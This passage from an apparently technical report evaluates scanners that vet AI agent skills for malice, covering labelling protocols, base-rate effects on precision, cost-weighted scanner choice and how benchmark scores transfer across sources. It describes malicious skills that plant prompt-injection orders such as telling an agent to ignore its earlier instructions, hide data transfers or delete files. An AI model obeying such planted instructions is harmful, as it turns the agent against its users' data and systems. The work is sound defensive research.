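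The label "suspicious" can also apply to honest work. ClawHub gave it to a Roku television controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer because the skill accepted commands through Telegram without properly disclosing this or clearly limiting who could send them.

### A security tool that quotes an attack

Suppose a company writes a skill that teaches its agent to check other skills for prompt injection. One of the skill's reference files quotes a typical attack, a sentence telling an agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and explains why it is dangerous.

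A pattern rule that searches for that sentence will flag the skill. Liu, Wang and colleagues used such a rule and classed this kind of instruction as high severity, so they would count the skill in their 5.2% unless the language model at the next stage classified the quotation as harmless. In a sandbox, the agent would probably read the example and do nothing harmful, so the skill would not be among the 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious.

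A reviewer who sees only the matching line can't tell which label is right, because that depends on what the skill tells the agent to do with the quoted attack. If it tells the agent to recognise the attack and report it, the skill is benign. If the wording is so careless that an agent might obey the example, the skill is vulnerable, though its author is honest. If another file directs the agent to carry out the quoted order, the skill is malicious.

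Such cases are common enough to affect a scanner's score. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their own scanner on 200 skills, four of the eight false alarms were security tools and two were documents that showed dangerous code without running it. The scanner flagged 67% of all security skills. When they read 60 of the flagged security skills, 68% looked like legitimate tools, but the rest had signs of real problems, such as hidden data transfers or deceptive descriptions. Exempting every skill labeled as a security tool would let those through.

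Ordinary business skills can cause similar false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a public library for research agents, reports that some scanner rules repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own access key and contacting their own service. Any company skill that connects to a customer database may be flagged for the same reason.

### Using the surrounding project to revise a verdict

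Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged skills with the surrounding GitHub projects. They started with 8,153 pairs of a flagged skill and a repository that contained it, drew 3,000 pairs at random, and were able to download the repositories for 2,887.

Each pair received two scores. The metadata score covered the project's age, size, activity and popularity. For the codebase score, a language model read up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the skill and the project dealt with the same subject, whether their code was similar and whether the project itself looked malicious. The team then calculated

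context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score

The average score was 58.5, and only 121 pairs (4.2%) scored below 40, the team's cutoff for weak support from the project. About 72% of skills matched their project's subject at least moderately, but only 38.5% had code that was at least moderately similar.

After this review, 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious, but that result depends heavily on the rule for keeping a pair on the list. A pair stayed only if the skill matched its project, the project itself looked suspicious, and the project was not a security tool. The rule would therefore have removed a malicious skill planted in an honest project. Such a skill might have been among the 121 pairs with weak support, and keeping all of those would have raised the suspicious share to between 4.2% and 4.7%.

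The 0.52% is the share of suspicious skills among those that two scanners had already flagged. It is easy to misread as a share of all 238,180 skills collected, because the paper's abstract gives it right after describing the full collection. It also doesn't correct the 46.8% figure for ClawHub, because the team excluded ClawHub's skills from this analysis for lack of GitHub context.

The review cost about $24 for the whole sample, so a company could easily afford to use it to decide which flagged skills people should read first. It is less useful for labeling skills, because the model reads only a small part of each project.

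### What counts as evidence that a skill is benign

Testers need evidence for benign labels too. "Not flagged" means only that particular scanners found nothing, and Xiong and Zhang's annotators wanted about a quarter of unflagged skills reviewed.

Popularity is not a much better sign that a skill is safe. On the SkillsMP marketplace, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 5.8% of the skills with the fewest stars and 6.6% of those with the most. On ClawHub, the rate fell from 4.6% among the least downloaded skills to 2.0% among the most downloaded. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that download counts can be inflated, and that some malicious skills had many downloads before their removal.

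Popular skills are still useful for measuring false alarms. Guo and colleagues chose the most downloaded ones for MalSkillBench because wrongly flagging them would affect the most users and because attackers often imitate them. Pandey and colleagues found that risky capabilities were more common among popular skills, which probably makes these skills harder for a scanner to clear. But someone still has to check that the popular skills used in a test are benign.

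The best of this evidence comes from people reading whole skills. Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from those their scanner had called benign, and reviewers who read every file found no missed threats. By the 3/n rule, up to 2.1% of the benign group, or about 125 skills, could still be malicious, which is a lot compared with the 206 that the scanner called malicious. The team did not report how many of those 206 verdicts its reviewers upheld. Metano Labs, which makes the scanner, employs three of the study's authors.

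Testers also have to decide which awkward but harmless skills belong in the benign set. One version of Badhe and colleagues' paper lists ten benign skills in the admission test, two of them "underspecified". The 20% false-rejection rate therefore means two rejections, possibly of those two skills. If so, a company that wants authors to explain their skills properly might not consider either rejection a mistake.

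### A labelling protocol

The builder of a test set should write the definitions before anyone labels a skill. Reviewers can then answer separate questions about the author's apparent intent, the harm the skill could do, any mistakes in the skill that an outsider could exploit, and whether company policy allows its actions. Koc and colleagues propose a similar approach for a future version of their dataset, which would derive the overall verdict from the separate answers. Under Xiong and Zhang's written rules, access to sensitive functions does not by itself justify a flag, and annotators can answer "insufficient evidence".

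Two reviewers should then label each skill independently, without seeing any scanner's results. In the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that pace, labelling 200 skills twice takes 100 to 200 hours of skilled work, which helps explain why many benchmarks rely on automated labels.

The builder should publish the reviewers' agreement from before they discussed their differences, along with a small table of how often each pair of labels occurred, because a single agreement figure can be hard to interpret. Liu, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 and disagreements on 34 of 200 skills. If all 34 had been about whether a skill was vulnerable at all, kappa would be only about 0.6, so some probably concerned the type of vulnerability. Liu, Chen and colleagues report 94.5% agreement on 762 skills but mention only nine disagreements, which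 would make it 98.8%.

Testers should put skills that the reviewers still disagree about in a separate class. Suppose a scanner catches 90 of 100 skills that both reviewers call malicious and 5 of 20 disputed ones. Its false-admission rate is 10% if the testers leave out the disputed skills and 21% if they count them as malicious. Publishing both rates shows how much the result depends on the disputed skills.

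Supporters of large labelled collections could accept a verdict that reviewers agree on. They could also count deliberately planted attacks as malicious without further review, as Yang, Ying and colleagues did when they rechecked only the labels of skills found in the wild. Those who insist on observed behaviour would also require a record of the skill doing harm, and would treat the rest as unconfirmed. Supporters of stage-by-stage testing would also need each label to include the stage the problem affects. The registry operators would keep "suspicious" as a separate label. One test set could serve all four groups if it recorded the evidence for each label, because each group could then select the skills that meet its own standard.

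## What error rates mean when malicious skills are rare

By the stricter definitions, about two or three in every 1,000 skills in large public collections are malicious, compared with one in two in many benchmarks. A scanner could have the same error rates on both and still be far less precise on the public collections, because so few skills there are malicious.

### From error rates to precision

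Suppose that people submit N skills and that a share b of them are malicious. A scanner with a false-admission rate m and a false-rejection rate r will correctly reject Nb(1 − m) malicious skills and wrongly reject N(1 − b)r benign ones. When these counts go into the formula for precision, N cancels out:

precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)r)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) first made the argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. It imagines a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% would be real at a rate of one in 1,000.

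Malicious skills are about 150 times as common as those records, so skill scanners don't need to be quite as accurate. But even a scanner that catches nearly every malicious skill needs a false-rejection rate no higher than about the base rate for half of its rejections to be correct. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, it can wrongly reject only about three in every 1,000 benign skills.

### Two scanners and 10,000 submissions

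Suppose 30 of 10,000 submissions are malicious, and two scanners vet them with the error rates that Guo and colleagues measured on MalSkillBench. Sentry's full mode had a false-admission rate of 1.6% and a false-rejection rate of 23.4%. VirusTotal's rates were 78.4% and 0.1%, respectively.

| | Sentry, full mode | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills admitted, of 30 | 0.5 | 23.5 |
| Benign skills rejected, of 9,970 | about 2,340 | 10 |
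| Precision | 1.2% | 39% |
| Precision on MalSkillBench | 80.5% | 99.5% |

On the benchmark, four out of five of Sentry's rejections were correct. In a library where malicious skills are rare, only about one in 80 would be correct, even though the scanner is no worse at telling malicious skills from benign ones.

VirusTotal's estimated precision of 39% is unreliable because it is based on only four false alarms among 4,000 benign skills that VirusTotal had helped to screen. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.04% to 0.26%, so precision could be anywhere from 20% to 62%. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub's review called clean. At that rate, it would reject about 440 benign skills and its precision would be 1.5%, hardly better than Sentry's.

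Tests with few benign skills leave the false-alarm rate even more uncertain. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), the paper on SkillFortify, reports no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but the interval around that result reaches 1.4%. At that rate, SkillFortify would wrongly reject about 140 benign skills in the example. Since it caught 93% of the malicious skills in the test, its precision in the example could be as low as 17%.

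*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner that combines pattern rules, a sandbox and a language model. The scanner caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 benign ones, so its precision, the share of flagged skills that were malicious, was 93%. With the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would be 3% in a library of 10,000 skills with 30 malicious ones.

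A company can calculate an upper limit on a scanner's precision without labelling any skills, because precision can't exceed the base rate of malicious skills divided by the share of skills flagged. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, ClawHub's own scanner flagged 41.9% of skills as suspicious. Even if 5% of the registry had been malicious, no more than 12% of the flagged skills could have been malicious.

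### Weighing the two errors by cost

Precision doesn't show which scanner to buy, because it ignores the malicious skills that get in. If a false admission costs A and a false rejection costs R, then

expected cost per submission = b × m × A + (1 − b) × r × R

In the example, Sentry admits 23 fewer malicious skills than VirusTotal but rejects about 2,325 more benign ones, or about 101 for each additional malicious skill it blocks. Sentry is therefore the better gate only if a false admission costs more than about 100 times as much as a false rejection. If a false rejection wastes $100 of staff time, an admitted malicious skill would have to cause more than about $10,000 of damage on average for Sentry to be the better choice.

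The break-even ratio depends heavily on the base rate. It is about 30 if 1% of submissions are malicious and about 300 if 0.1% are. On MalSkillBench it is 0.3, so Sentry looks better there even to a buyer who considers a wrongful rejection worse than an admitted attack. The ratio is less sensitive to doubts about VirusTotal, falling only from 101 to 82 with the 4.4% false-rejection rate from ClawHub.

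Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out expected costs for intrusion detectors and included the option of ignoring the detector. When attacks are rare enough or cheap enough, it costs less to dismiss every alarm. When they are common or ruinous, it costs less to treat everything as hostile. The same reasoning applies to the 12 scanner configurations that Guo and colleagues tested, at a base rate of 0.3%:

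| Cost of a false admission, as a multiple of a false rejection | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Admit everything |
| 1.5 to 79 | VirusTotal |
| 79 to 224 | AI-Infra-Guard |
| 224 to 15,700 | Sentry, full mode |
| Above 15,700 | Reject everything |

AI-Infra-Guard is the cheapest choice near the point where Sentry and VirusTotal cost the same, so a buyer who compared only those two would miss it.

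Someone still has to estimate the costs. Ulvila and Gaffney advise going through the steps that staff would take after a false alarm, and counting both the damage an intruder does before discovery and the work of restoring the system. They prefer an organisation's own records to industry surveys. Gu, Fogla and colleagues object in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* that cost-based scoring is confusing, and two honest analysts could indeed value a stolen customer database very differently. But a rough estimate is often enough, because a company only needs to know which row of the table it is in, and most rows cover a wide range.

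### Why accuracy and F1 can't settle the choice

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected harm when both kinds of error are equally harmful. It also reports that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences surveyed.

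| | Sentry, full mode | VirusTotal | Admitting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MalSkillBench | 87.4% | 61.0% | 50.4% |
| Accuracy with 30 malicious in 10,000 | 76.6% | 99.67% | 99.70% |
| F1 on MalSkillBench | 0.886 | 0.355 | 0 |
| F1 with 30 malicious in 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.28 | 0 |

When malicious skills are rare, having no scanner is the most accurate policy in the table. F1 does not rank that policy first, but like accuracy, it reverses the order of Sentry and VirusTotal when the base rate changes. At the low base rate, F1 would put VirusTotal far ahead even for a company that could not survive one admitted attack.

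A low false-rejection rate is also inadequate as a single measure. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a scanner that wrongly flagged 1.13% of benign files, compared with 17.4% and 50.4% for two rivals. A version of one rival that uses a language model had an even lower rate, 0.73%, but it flagged only 38 files in the whole test, 27 of them malicious. *SkillGate* attributes the low rate to how rarely this version flags anything.

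### Choosing a scanner's settings

The cost formula can also compare different settings of the same scanner. *MalSkills* tested its scanner with five language models on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it caught 92 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five benign ones; with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it caught 95 and wrongly flagged 24. Among 10,000 skills, 30 of them malicious, using Gemini instead of GPT would catch about one more malicious skill and reject about 1,900 more benign ones. Switching to Gemini would lower the total cost only if a false admission cost more than 2,100 times as much as a false rejection. The difference of three catches in 100 could also easily be chance.

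If a scanner gave each skill a reliable probability of being malicious, the rejection threshold would depend only on the costs of the two kinds of error. Flores and colleagues' result implies that a company should reject a skill when that probability exceeds R / (A + R), where R is the cost of a false rejection and A is the cost of a false admission. For a company that considers a false admission 100 times as costly as a false rejection, the threshold is about 1%. This company should reject even a skill that is 98% likely to be harmless, because rejecting it has a lower expected cost than admitting it.

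Scanner scores are rarely probabilities of this kind, though, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn that the score from their sandbox stage is not one. Testers then have to find a good threshold by trial, and if they try thresholds on the same skills they use for the final test, the results will make the scanner look better than it is. For the scanners they judged by number of alerts, Truong-Le and colleagues chose each threshold on a separate development set and kept it unchanged for the test. A development set that is half malicious can still lead to the wrong threshold unless the tester weights the errors by the expected base rate.

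### Sending flagged skills to reviewers

When flagged skills go to a human reviewer, a false alarm takes some of the reviewer's time, but the company doesn't lose a useful skill. This makes a sensitive scanner more attractive, because a false admission now does much more harm than a false alarm.

Sentry would send about 2,365 of the 10,000 skills to the review queue. Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill. At that rate, reviewing the queue would take roughly 590 to 1,180 hours, or 20 to 40 hours for each malicious skill found. VirusTotal's queue would hold about 16 skills and take at most a day to review, but it would leave out 23 or 24 malicious skills.

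Reviewers also make mistakes, and probably make more of them when nearly every alarm is false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cited research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false. In Sentry's queue, almost 99% would be false. *Hacking The Human* found a related problem in an email experiment. It describes a prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of signals when those signals are rare. Each participant handled 300 emails, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the messages.

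If reviewers missed a fifth of the malicious skills in Sentry's queue, the number admitted to the library would rise from 0.5 to 6.4. A company should therefore measure the false-admission rate of the scanner and reviewers together.

Planting known malicious skills in the queue would measure the reviewers' share of the misses, and might also reduce it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among many Ls, with a T present in 10% of trials. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added trials that always contained a T and were followed by feedback. In a later experiment with two target letters, the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the added trials. Reading code is a very different task, but the result suggests that planted skills should cover several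 kinds of attack.

### Skills that get no clear verdict

A scanner that crashes or returns no answer on 2% of submissions would leave 200 of the 10,000 skills without a verdict. If it fails equally often on malicious and benign skills, on average fewer than one of the 200 would be malicious. If VirusTotal failed at this rate, rejecting all 200 would block about 200 benign skills, compared with its ten ordinary false alarms. If Sentry did, admitting all 200 would more than double the number of malicious skills that get past it. When a scanner has a very low rate of false alarms or missed malicious skills, the rule for handling missing verdicts can matter more than those errors.

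*MalSkills* shows how such a rule changes a published score. Cisco's scanner gave some skills an in-between label such as "suspicious", which creates the same problem as an abstention. *MalSkills* counted these verdicts as neither right nor wrong, so it scored the scanner on 191 of the 200 skills. Of the nine it left out, three were malicious and six were benign.

| How to count the nine skills | False-admission rate | False-rejection rate |
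|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Count them as admitted | 7.0% | 22.0% |
| Count them as rejected | 4.0% | 28.0% |

Leaving out skills without a verdict gives a false-admission rate close to the best case and a false-rejection rate near the lower end. The tester should count these skills as admitted or rejected, depending on what the company will do with them. If the company hasn't decided, the tester can report both sets of error rates and the share of skills without a verdict.

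Human reviewers also leave some skills undecided. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) excludes every skill on which its two reviewers disagreed and reports that 131 of the remaining 158 flagged skills were malicious, a precision of 83%. If ten disputed skills were added and all proved benign, precision would fall to 78%.

### MalSkills in the test and in the field

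*MalSkills* is one of the few scanners with results from both a balanced test and a large public collection. In the balanced test, it caught 92 of 100 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 benign ones. The team then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them.

Precision fell from 95% to 65%, which *MalSkills* attributes to the rarity of malicious skills in the wild. But the base-rate formula predicts a much larger fall. A false-rejection rate of 5% would have produced about 7,500 false flags and a precision of around 5%, whereas only 220 of the scanner's flags went unconfirmed.

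*MalSkills* says that the false-alarm rate in the field can't be computed, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged skills were benign. That is true of the exact rate, but the unknown number barely affects it. The rate was about 0.15% if nearly all the skills were benign, and 0.16% if 10,000 of the unflagged skills were malicious. Even if all 620 flags had been wrong, it would have been about 0.4%. The rate in the balanced test, five in 100, was therefore more than ten times too high as a forecast. Chance can't explain the difference, since the 95% interval for the balanced test's rate starts at about 2%.

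The choice of benign skills is a more likely reason. The test used popular skills from ClawHub, and most of the false alarms were on skills with installation steps, scheduled jobs or web scraping. Many ordinary skills in the seven registries may have none of these. A company whose skills mostly install software and connect to internal systems could see a rate closer to 5%.

The scanner's precision also differed between registries. Reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flags on ClawHub (91%) but only 25 of 97 on Skills Directory (26%), although the team had collected similar numbers of skills from each. Confirmed attacks were about eight times as common on ClawHub, which explains part of the gap. The scanner also raised more false alarms on Skills Directory. At ClawHub's false-alarm rate, its precision there would have been about 56%.

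Nobody reviewed the 149,488 skills the scanner passed, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown. It missed about 35 if it caught 92% of the malicious skills, as in the test, and 400 if it caught half. The low false-alarm rate does not show that it missed few, because a scanner that flags fewer benign skills in the field may also flag fewer malicious ones.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged skills would help, but the sample would have to be large. By the 3/n rule, if reviewers found no attacks in a sample of 300, there could still be up to about 1,500 missed attacks. To show that there were fewer than 100, they would have to read almost 4,500 skills without finding one, which would take more than 1,100 hours.

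### A firm that scanned its own library

Workloft, a small firm that runs its own AI agents, has published two accounts of using NVIDIA's SkillSpector without its language model. Both are anecdotal, but they come from a working library. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, September 2026) reports that nearly all of the 15 were official plugins from vendors whose tools the firm uses. All six skills that Workloft wrote itself passed. Churchill recommends scanning every new skill but never letting the scanner block one automatically.

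*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a scan of 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, some not yet installed. SkillSpector produced 276 findings rated high or critical, excluding thousands of alerts from one rule about bundled software packages. Workloft read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven accurately described risky settings or habits, and the other 269 were false alarms. The firm had built a gate by November.

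They then planted ten malicious skills of their own, and the gate, which blocks anything with a high or critical finding, stopped nine. SkillSpector's default threshold would have let four through. Ten skills are too few to estimate the gate's false-admission rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The false-rejection rate is less uncertain. The gate would block 41 of the 107 harmless items, or 38%, with an interval of 30% to 48%. If a company with 30 malicious skills in 10,000 submissions had the same rates, about one in 140 blocked skills would be malicious. At Workloft, a person looks at each blocked skill.

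## Whether scores carry over to new sources and business domains

Workloft could test its gate on its own skills, but most buyers have only published scores, which were measured on other people's skills. Wang and colleagues built MaliciousSkillBench, released in August 2026, to study how well such scores carry over. They pooled 13 public collections, then tested detectors on whole collections excluded from training.

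### Combining 13 collections

The 13 collections hold 182,699 records, but few of them make good test cases. Wang and colleagues accepted a record as malicious only if they could obtain the skill's text, trace it to a fixed version of its collection and find evidence of malice there. They did not accept a scanner's verdict alone, or a label such as "vulnerable" or "suspicious". Eleven collections supplied 8,414 malicious records under these rules. The other two supplied none, because ClawHub's dataset has only automated labels and Skill-Inject, a benchmark of attacks on agents, pairs attack instructions with tasks instead of supplying finished malicious skills.

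Removing exact copies left 7,562, and also removing copies with small formatting differences left 7,539. Some of the copying was between collections. About 73% of the malicious records in a small collection called Agent Skill Malware also appear in MalSkillBench, so a scanner that does well on both was tested twice on many of the same records.

Many of the remaining skills are variations on a shared template. To find them, the team's software replaced details such as names, web addresses and file paths with placeholders, then scored the similarity of pairs of skills:

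similarity = 0.36P + 0.28W + 0.14L + 0.12B + 0.10C

P is the overlap in three-word sequences, W is the similarity in word frequencies, L is the overlap in structural lines, B is the overlap in words for behaviour such as reading files or sending data, and C is how far one text contains the other's words. Two skills went into the same family if they scored at least 0.68 as a pair or were connected through a chain of such pairs. This produced 4,588 families, of which 3,219 had a single member and the largest had 146. A language model reviewed 72 pairs from within families, without seeing their scores, and classified every pair as sharing a template. Nobody checked how many related skills the method had failed to link.

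Another 34 texts had conflicting labels. For example, AgentTrap contains four copies of one spreadsheet skill, two labelled malicious and two labelled benign, probably because the labels apply to the surrounding test rather than the skill's text. Wang and colleagues dropped all 34, which left 7,505 malicious skills.

The standard for benign skills was equally strict. Only 2,251 of 48,217 candidates had good enough evidence, and 2,235 remained after copies and conflicts were removed. SkillTrustBench supplied 73% of the 2,251.

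### Random, family-disjoint and source-disjoint splits

A detector that learns from examples needs one set of skills for training and another for testing. The best of Wang and colleagues' learned detectors is a simple one, a linear classifier that gives a weight to each word and pair of words in a skill's SKILL.md file. They split the benchmark in several ways:

- A random split puts 70% of the skills in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test. A test skill may be a near-copy of one in training, so the detector can do well by recognising templates.
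- A family-disjoint split keeps each malicious family on one side.
- A source-disjoint split reserves three whole collections for the test: SkillHarm, the ATR Skill Security Benchmark and SkillFortifyBench.

Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes. A detector that flags every skill scores poorly on this measure. On the random test, it would get an F1 of 0.87 for the malicious class but a macro-F1 of only 0.435.

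| Split | Macro-F1 | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.932 | 53 of 1,501 (3.5%) | 42 of 447 (9.4%) |
| Family-disjoint | 0.916 | 81 of 1,501 (5.4%) | 39 of 447 (8.7%) |
| Source-disjoint | 0.665 | 37 of 839 (4.4%) | 340 of 545 (62.4%) |

Keeping each family on one side of the train-test split made little difference, but the team grouped only malicious skills into families, so near-copies of benign skills could still appear on both sides. On new collections, the detector still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of benign ones, which a company would not notice if it looked only at recall.

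Wang and colleagues tested two possible explanations. Malicious skills heavily outnumber benign ones in the benchmark, so the team repeated the experiment with equal numbers of each. The detector still flagged 43.3% of benign skills. Removing stock phrases left by attack generators made almost no difference.

A narrow range of benign training examples is a more likely cause. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reused the benchmark and listed what each split contains. In the source-disjoint split, 1,478 of the 1,521 benign training skills (97%) come from SkillTrustBench. The detector was trained on few benign skills from elsewhere, which could explain why it treated unfamiliar skills as malicious. The 62.4% is also less general than it looks, because only two of the three reserved collections contain benign skills.

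High recall doesn't always carry over to new sources either. When Wang and colleagues held out only AgentTrap for testing, the same kind of detector caught 67% of the malicious skills in it and flagged 42 of the 45 benign ones.

Like the word-based detector, SkillScreen, a small language model that Huang, Quan and colleagues trained on labelled skills, flagged many more benign skills in the source-disjoint test. The share it flagged rose from 3.3% in the family-disjoint test to 36.0%, while its recall changed little, from 95.6% to 97.3%. GPT-5.5, which judged the skills without any training examples, flagged about 1% of benign skills in both tests, but its recall fell from 72.1% to 42.8%. On skills from new sources, a scanner like SkillScreen could therefore reject many more benign skills, while one like GPT-5.5 could admit many more attacks.

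### Three ready-made scanners on the same test

Wang and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the source-disjoint test:

| Scanner | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |

These figures are a poor guide to how the scanners perform in normal use. The scanners received only each skill's SKILL.md file, without its scripts, and ran without a language model. Cisco's scanner also ran with an older version of one component than it requires. The results also don't measure transfer in the same sense as before, because these scanners were not trained on the rest of the benchmark.

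SkillFortify's high score on its developer's own benchmark did not carry over to the other two collections. The published rates imply that it caught 87 of the 90 malicious skills from that benchmark and flagged none of the 90 benign ones. On the other two collections, it caught 16.7% of malicious skills and flagged 59.8% of benign ones.

### One scanner across several benchmarks

The table below shows results for Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector from several tests. OASB is the Open Agent Security Benchmark, and Qwen3.6 is an open-weight language model. "High" means the scanner blocks any skill with a finding rated high or critical. The false-alarm rates for OASB, SkillTrustBench and MaliciousAgentSkillsBench are derived from the recall and F1 figures that Yang, Ying and colleagues published.

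| Scanner | Test | Version, mode and threshold | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | MaliciousSkillBench (Wang and colleagues) | Rules, SKILL.md only, high | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Cisco | OASB (Yang, Ying and colleagues) | 2.0.11, rules, high | 7.5% | 0% |
| Cisco | OASB (same study) | 2.0.11, with Qwen3.6, high | 96.8% | 0% |
| Cisco | SkillTrustBench (same study) | 2.0.11, rules, high | 74.7% | 18.7% |
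| Cisco | SkillTrustBench (same study) | 2.0.11, with Qwen3.6, high | 96.0% | 25.3% |
| Cisco | 80 malicious and 60 benign skills (Truong-Le and colleagues) | Rules, conventional settings | 91% | 55% |
| SkillSpector | MaliciousSkillBench (Wang and colleagues) | Rules, SKILL.md only, "do not install" | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| SkillSpector | MaliciousSkillBench (same study) | Rules, SKILL.md only, "caution" or worse | 15.1% | 4.2% |
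| SkillSpector | SkillTrustBench (Yang, Ying and colleagues) | 2.1.5, rules, "do not install" | 80.7% | 28.0% |
| SkillSpector | MaliciousAgentSkillsBench (same study) | 2.1.5, rules, "do not install" | 95.8% | 11.8% |
| SkillSpector | MaliciousAgentSkillsBench (same study) | 2.1.5, with Qwen3.6, "do not install" | 48.4% | 11.8% |

The choice of test skills alone can greatly change recall. With the same version, mode and threshold, Cisco's rules caught 74.7% of attacks in SkillTrustBench but 7.5% in OASB, where the attacks are written in ordinary language and give the rules little to match. The rules caught none of the attacks in Skill-Inject.

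A scanner's configuration can also change its scores. Adding Qwen3.6 to Cisco's scanner raised its recall on OASB from 7.5% to 96.8%. On MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, adding the same model halved SkillSpector's recall, because SkillSpector lets the model discard findings. Scores also depend on which model is used. On the same benchmark, Cisco's scanner caught 91.6% of malicious skills with Qwen3.6 and 38.9% with GPT-5.4.

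The very low scores on MaliciousSkillBench come mostly from how the test was set up. Cisco's rules caught about 480 of its 7,505 malicious skills. Roughly 2,780 of the 7,505 come from SkillTrustBench, so the scanner caught at most 17% of those, even if all 480 were among them. When Yang, Ying and colleagues gave the same scanner complete skills from SkillTrustBench, it caught 74.7%. The missing scripts are the most obvious difference, though the scanner's version and its outdated component may also have contributed.

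Changing the version and threshold has a smaller but visible effect. Wang and colleagues measured SkillSpector's recall at 4.7%, while Huang, Quan and colleagues measured 10.5% on an almost identical family-disjoint test, using version 2.12.0 and blocking skills with a risk score above 50.

Results can agree when set-ups are similar. Yang, Ying and colleagues' figures imply that Cisco's scanner with DeepSeek v4 Flash flagged 22.7% of normal skills in SkillTrustBench, close to the 24% that Tencent reported with the same model. A vendor's score therefore needs to come with the scanner's version, mode, model and threshold, and a list of the files it was allowed to read.

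A tool may give different verdicts on the same skill even when the set-up is unchanged. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 three times on MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, and 57.4% of the skills did not get the same verdict every time. F1 still varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.027, because errors on some skills cancelled out errors on others. If a company scanned each skill only once, its decisions would depend partly on chance, and the benchmark score would not show this.

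### A test for several business domains

Most public collections mix many kinds of work, so a scanner could do equally well on all of them and still be bad at vetting finance skills. Accuracy is likely to differ somewhat between domains. Yang, Ying and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms, and 36% concerned access to credentials, settings or other local data. Nearly half of those were routine dealings with a service, such as a phone-call skill sending its access key back to the company that issued it. Sales and customer-support skills probably attract more of these alarms than document-editing skills because they constantly sign in to outside systems. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 also flagged a trading skill for lacking risk warnings and not asking for confirmation before live trades, which would rarely be a reason to flag a skill outside finance.

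To measure such differences, a company could list the domains in its own library, draw benign skills at random from each and have people check them. It could then copy those skills and add something malicious to each copy, so that every attack has a benign twin. *RuntimeTickets* contains 60 such pairs. In the largest group, which has 30 pairs, the twins typically differ by a single line.

Comparing a malicious skill with a benign twin shows whether a scanner is responding to the attack or to something else about the skill. SkillFortifyBench's malicious and benign skills share a template and differ only in their commands, such as one that deletes files and one that reports free disk space. SkillScreen flagged all 90 malicious skills, a recall of 100%, but also all 90 benign ones. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the benign skills. If testers count a pair as correct only when the scanner rejects the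 malicious skill and admits its twin, SkillScreen scores zero.

Twins, near-copies and skills with shared files also need to stay together when testers divide the collection into a tuning set and a final test set. This applies even to a ready-made scanner, because choosing its threshold is a kind of tuning. *LatentTriad* (2026), a study of a malicious-skill detector, did this by sorting 2,915 malicious-benign pairs into 1,954 groups of related skills and keeping each group within one of five parts, so no group was in both training and test.

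A shared subject should not be enough to link two skills, or every finance skill would end up in one group. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) tests software that finds copied skills, and includes 100 pairs of unrelated skills from the same category, such as two about managing servers with Kubernetes. A tool that passes this kind of test is better suited to finding copies than one that only compares vocabulary.

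The tuning set should cover every domain where the company will use the scanner. Huang, Quan and colleagues chose SkillScreen's thresholds using a validation set whose benign skills nearly all came from SkillTrustBench. SkillScreen flagged 8% to 11% of those benign skills, but with the same thresholds it flagged 56% to 64% of benign skills in the reserved collections.

The final report should give both error rates for each domain and identify the worst domain, since an average can hide it. SkillScreen's recall on the family-disjoint test falls from 95.6% to 79.1% when each collection is weighted equally, because the largest collections were also among the easiest for it.

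### How many skills each domain needs

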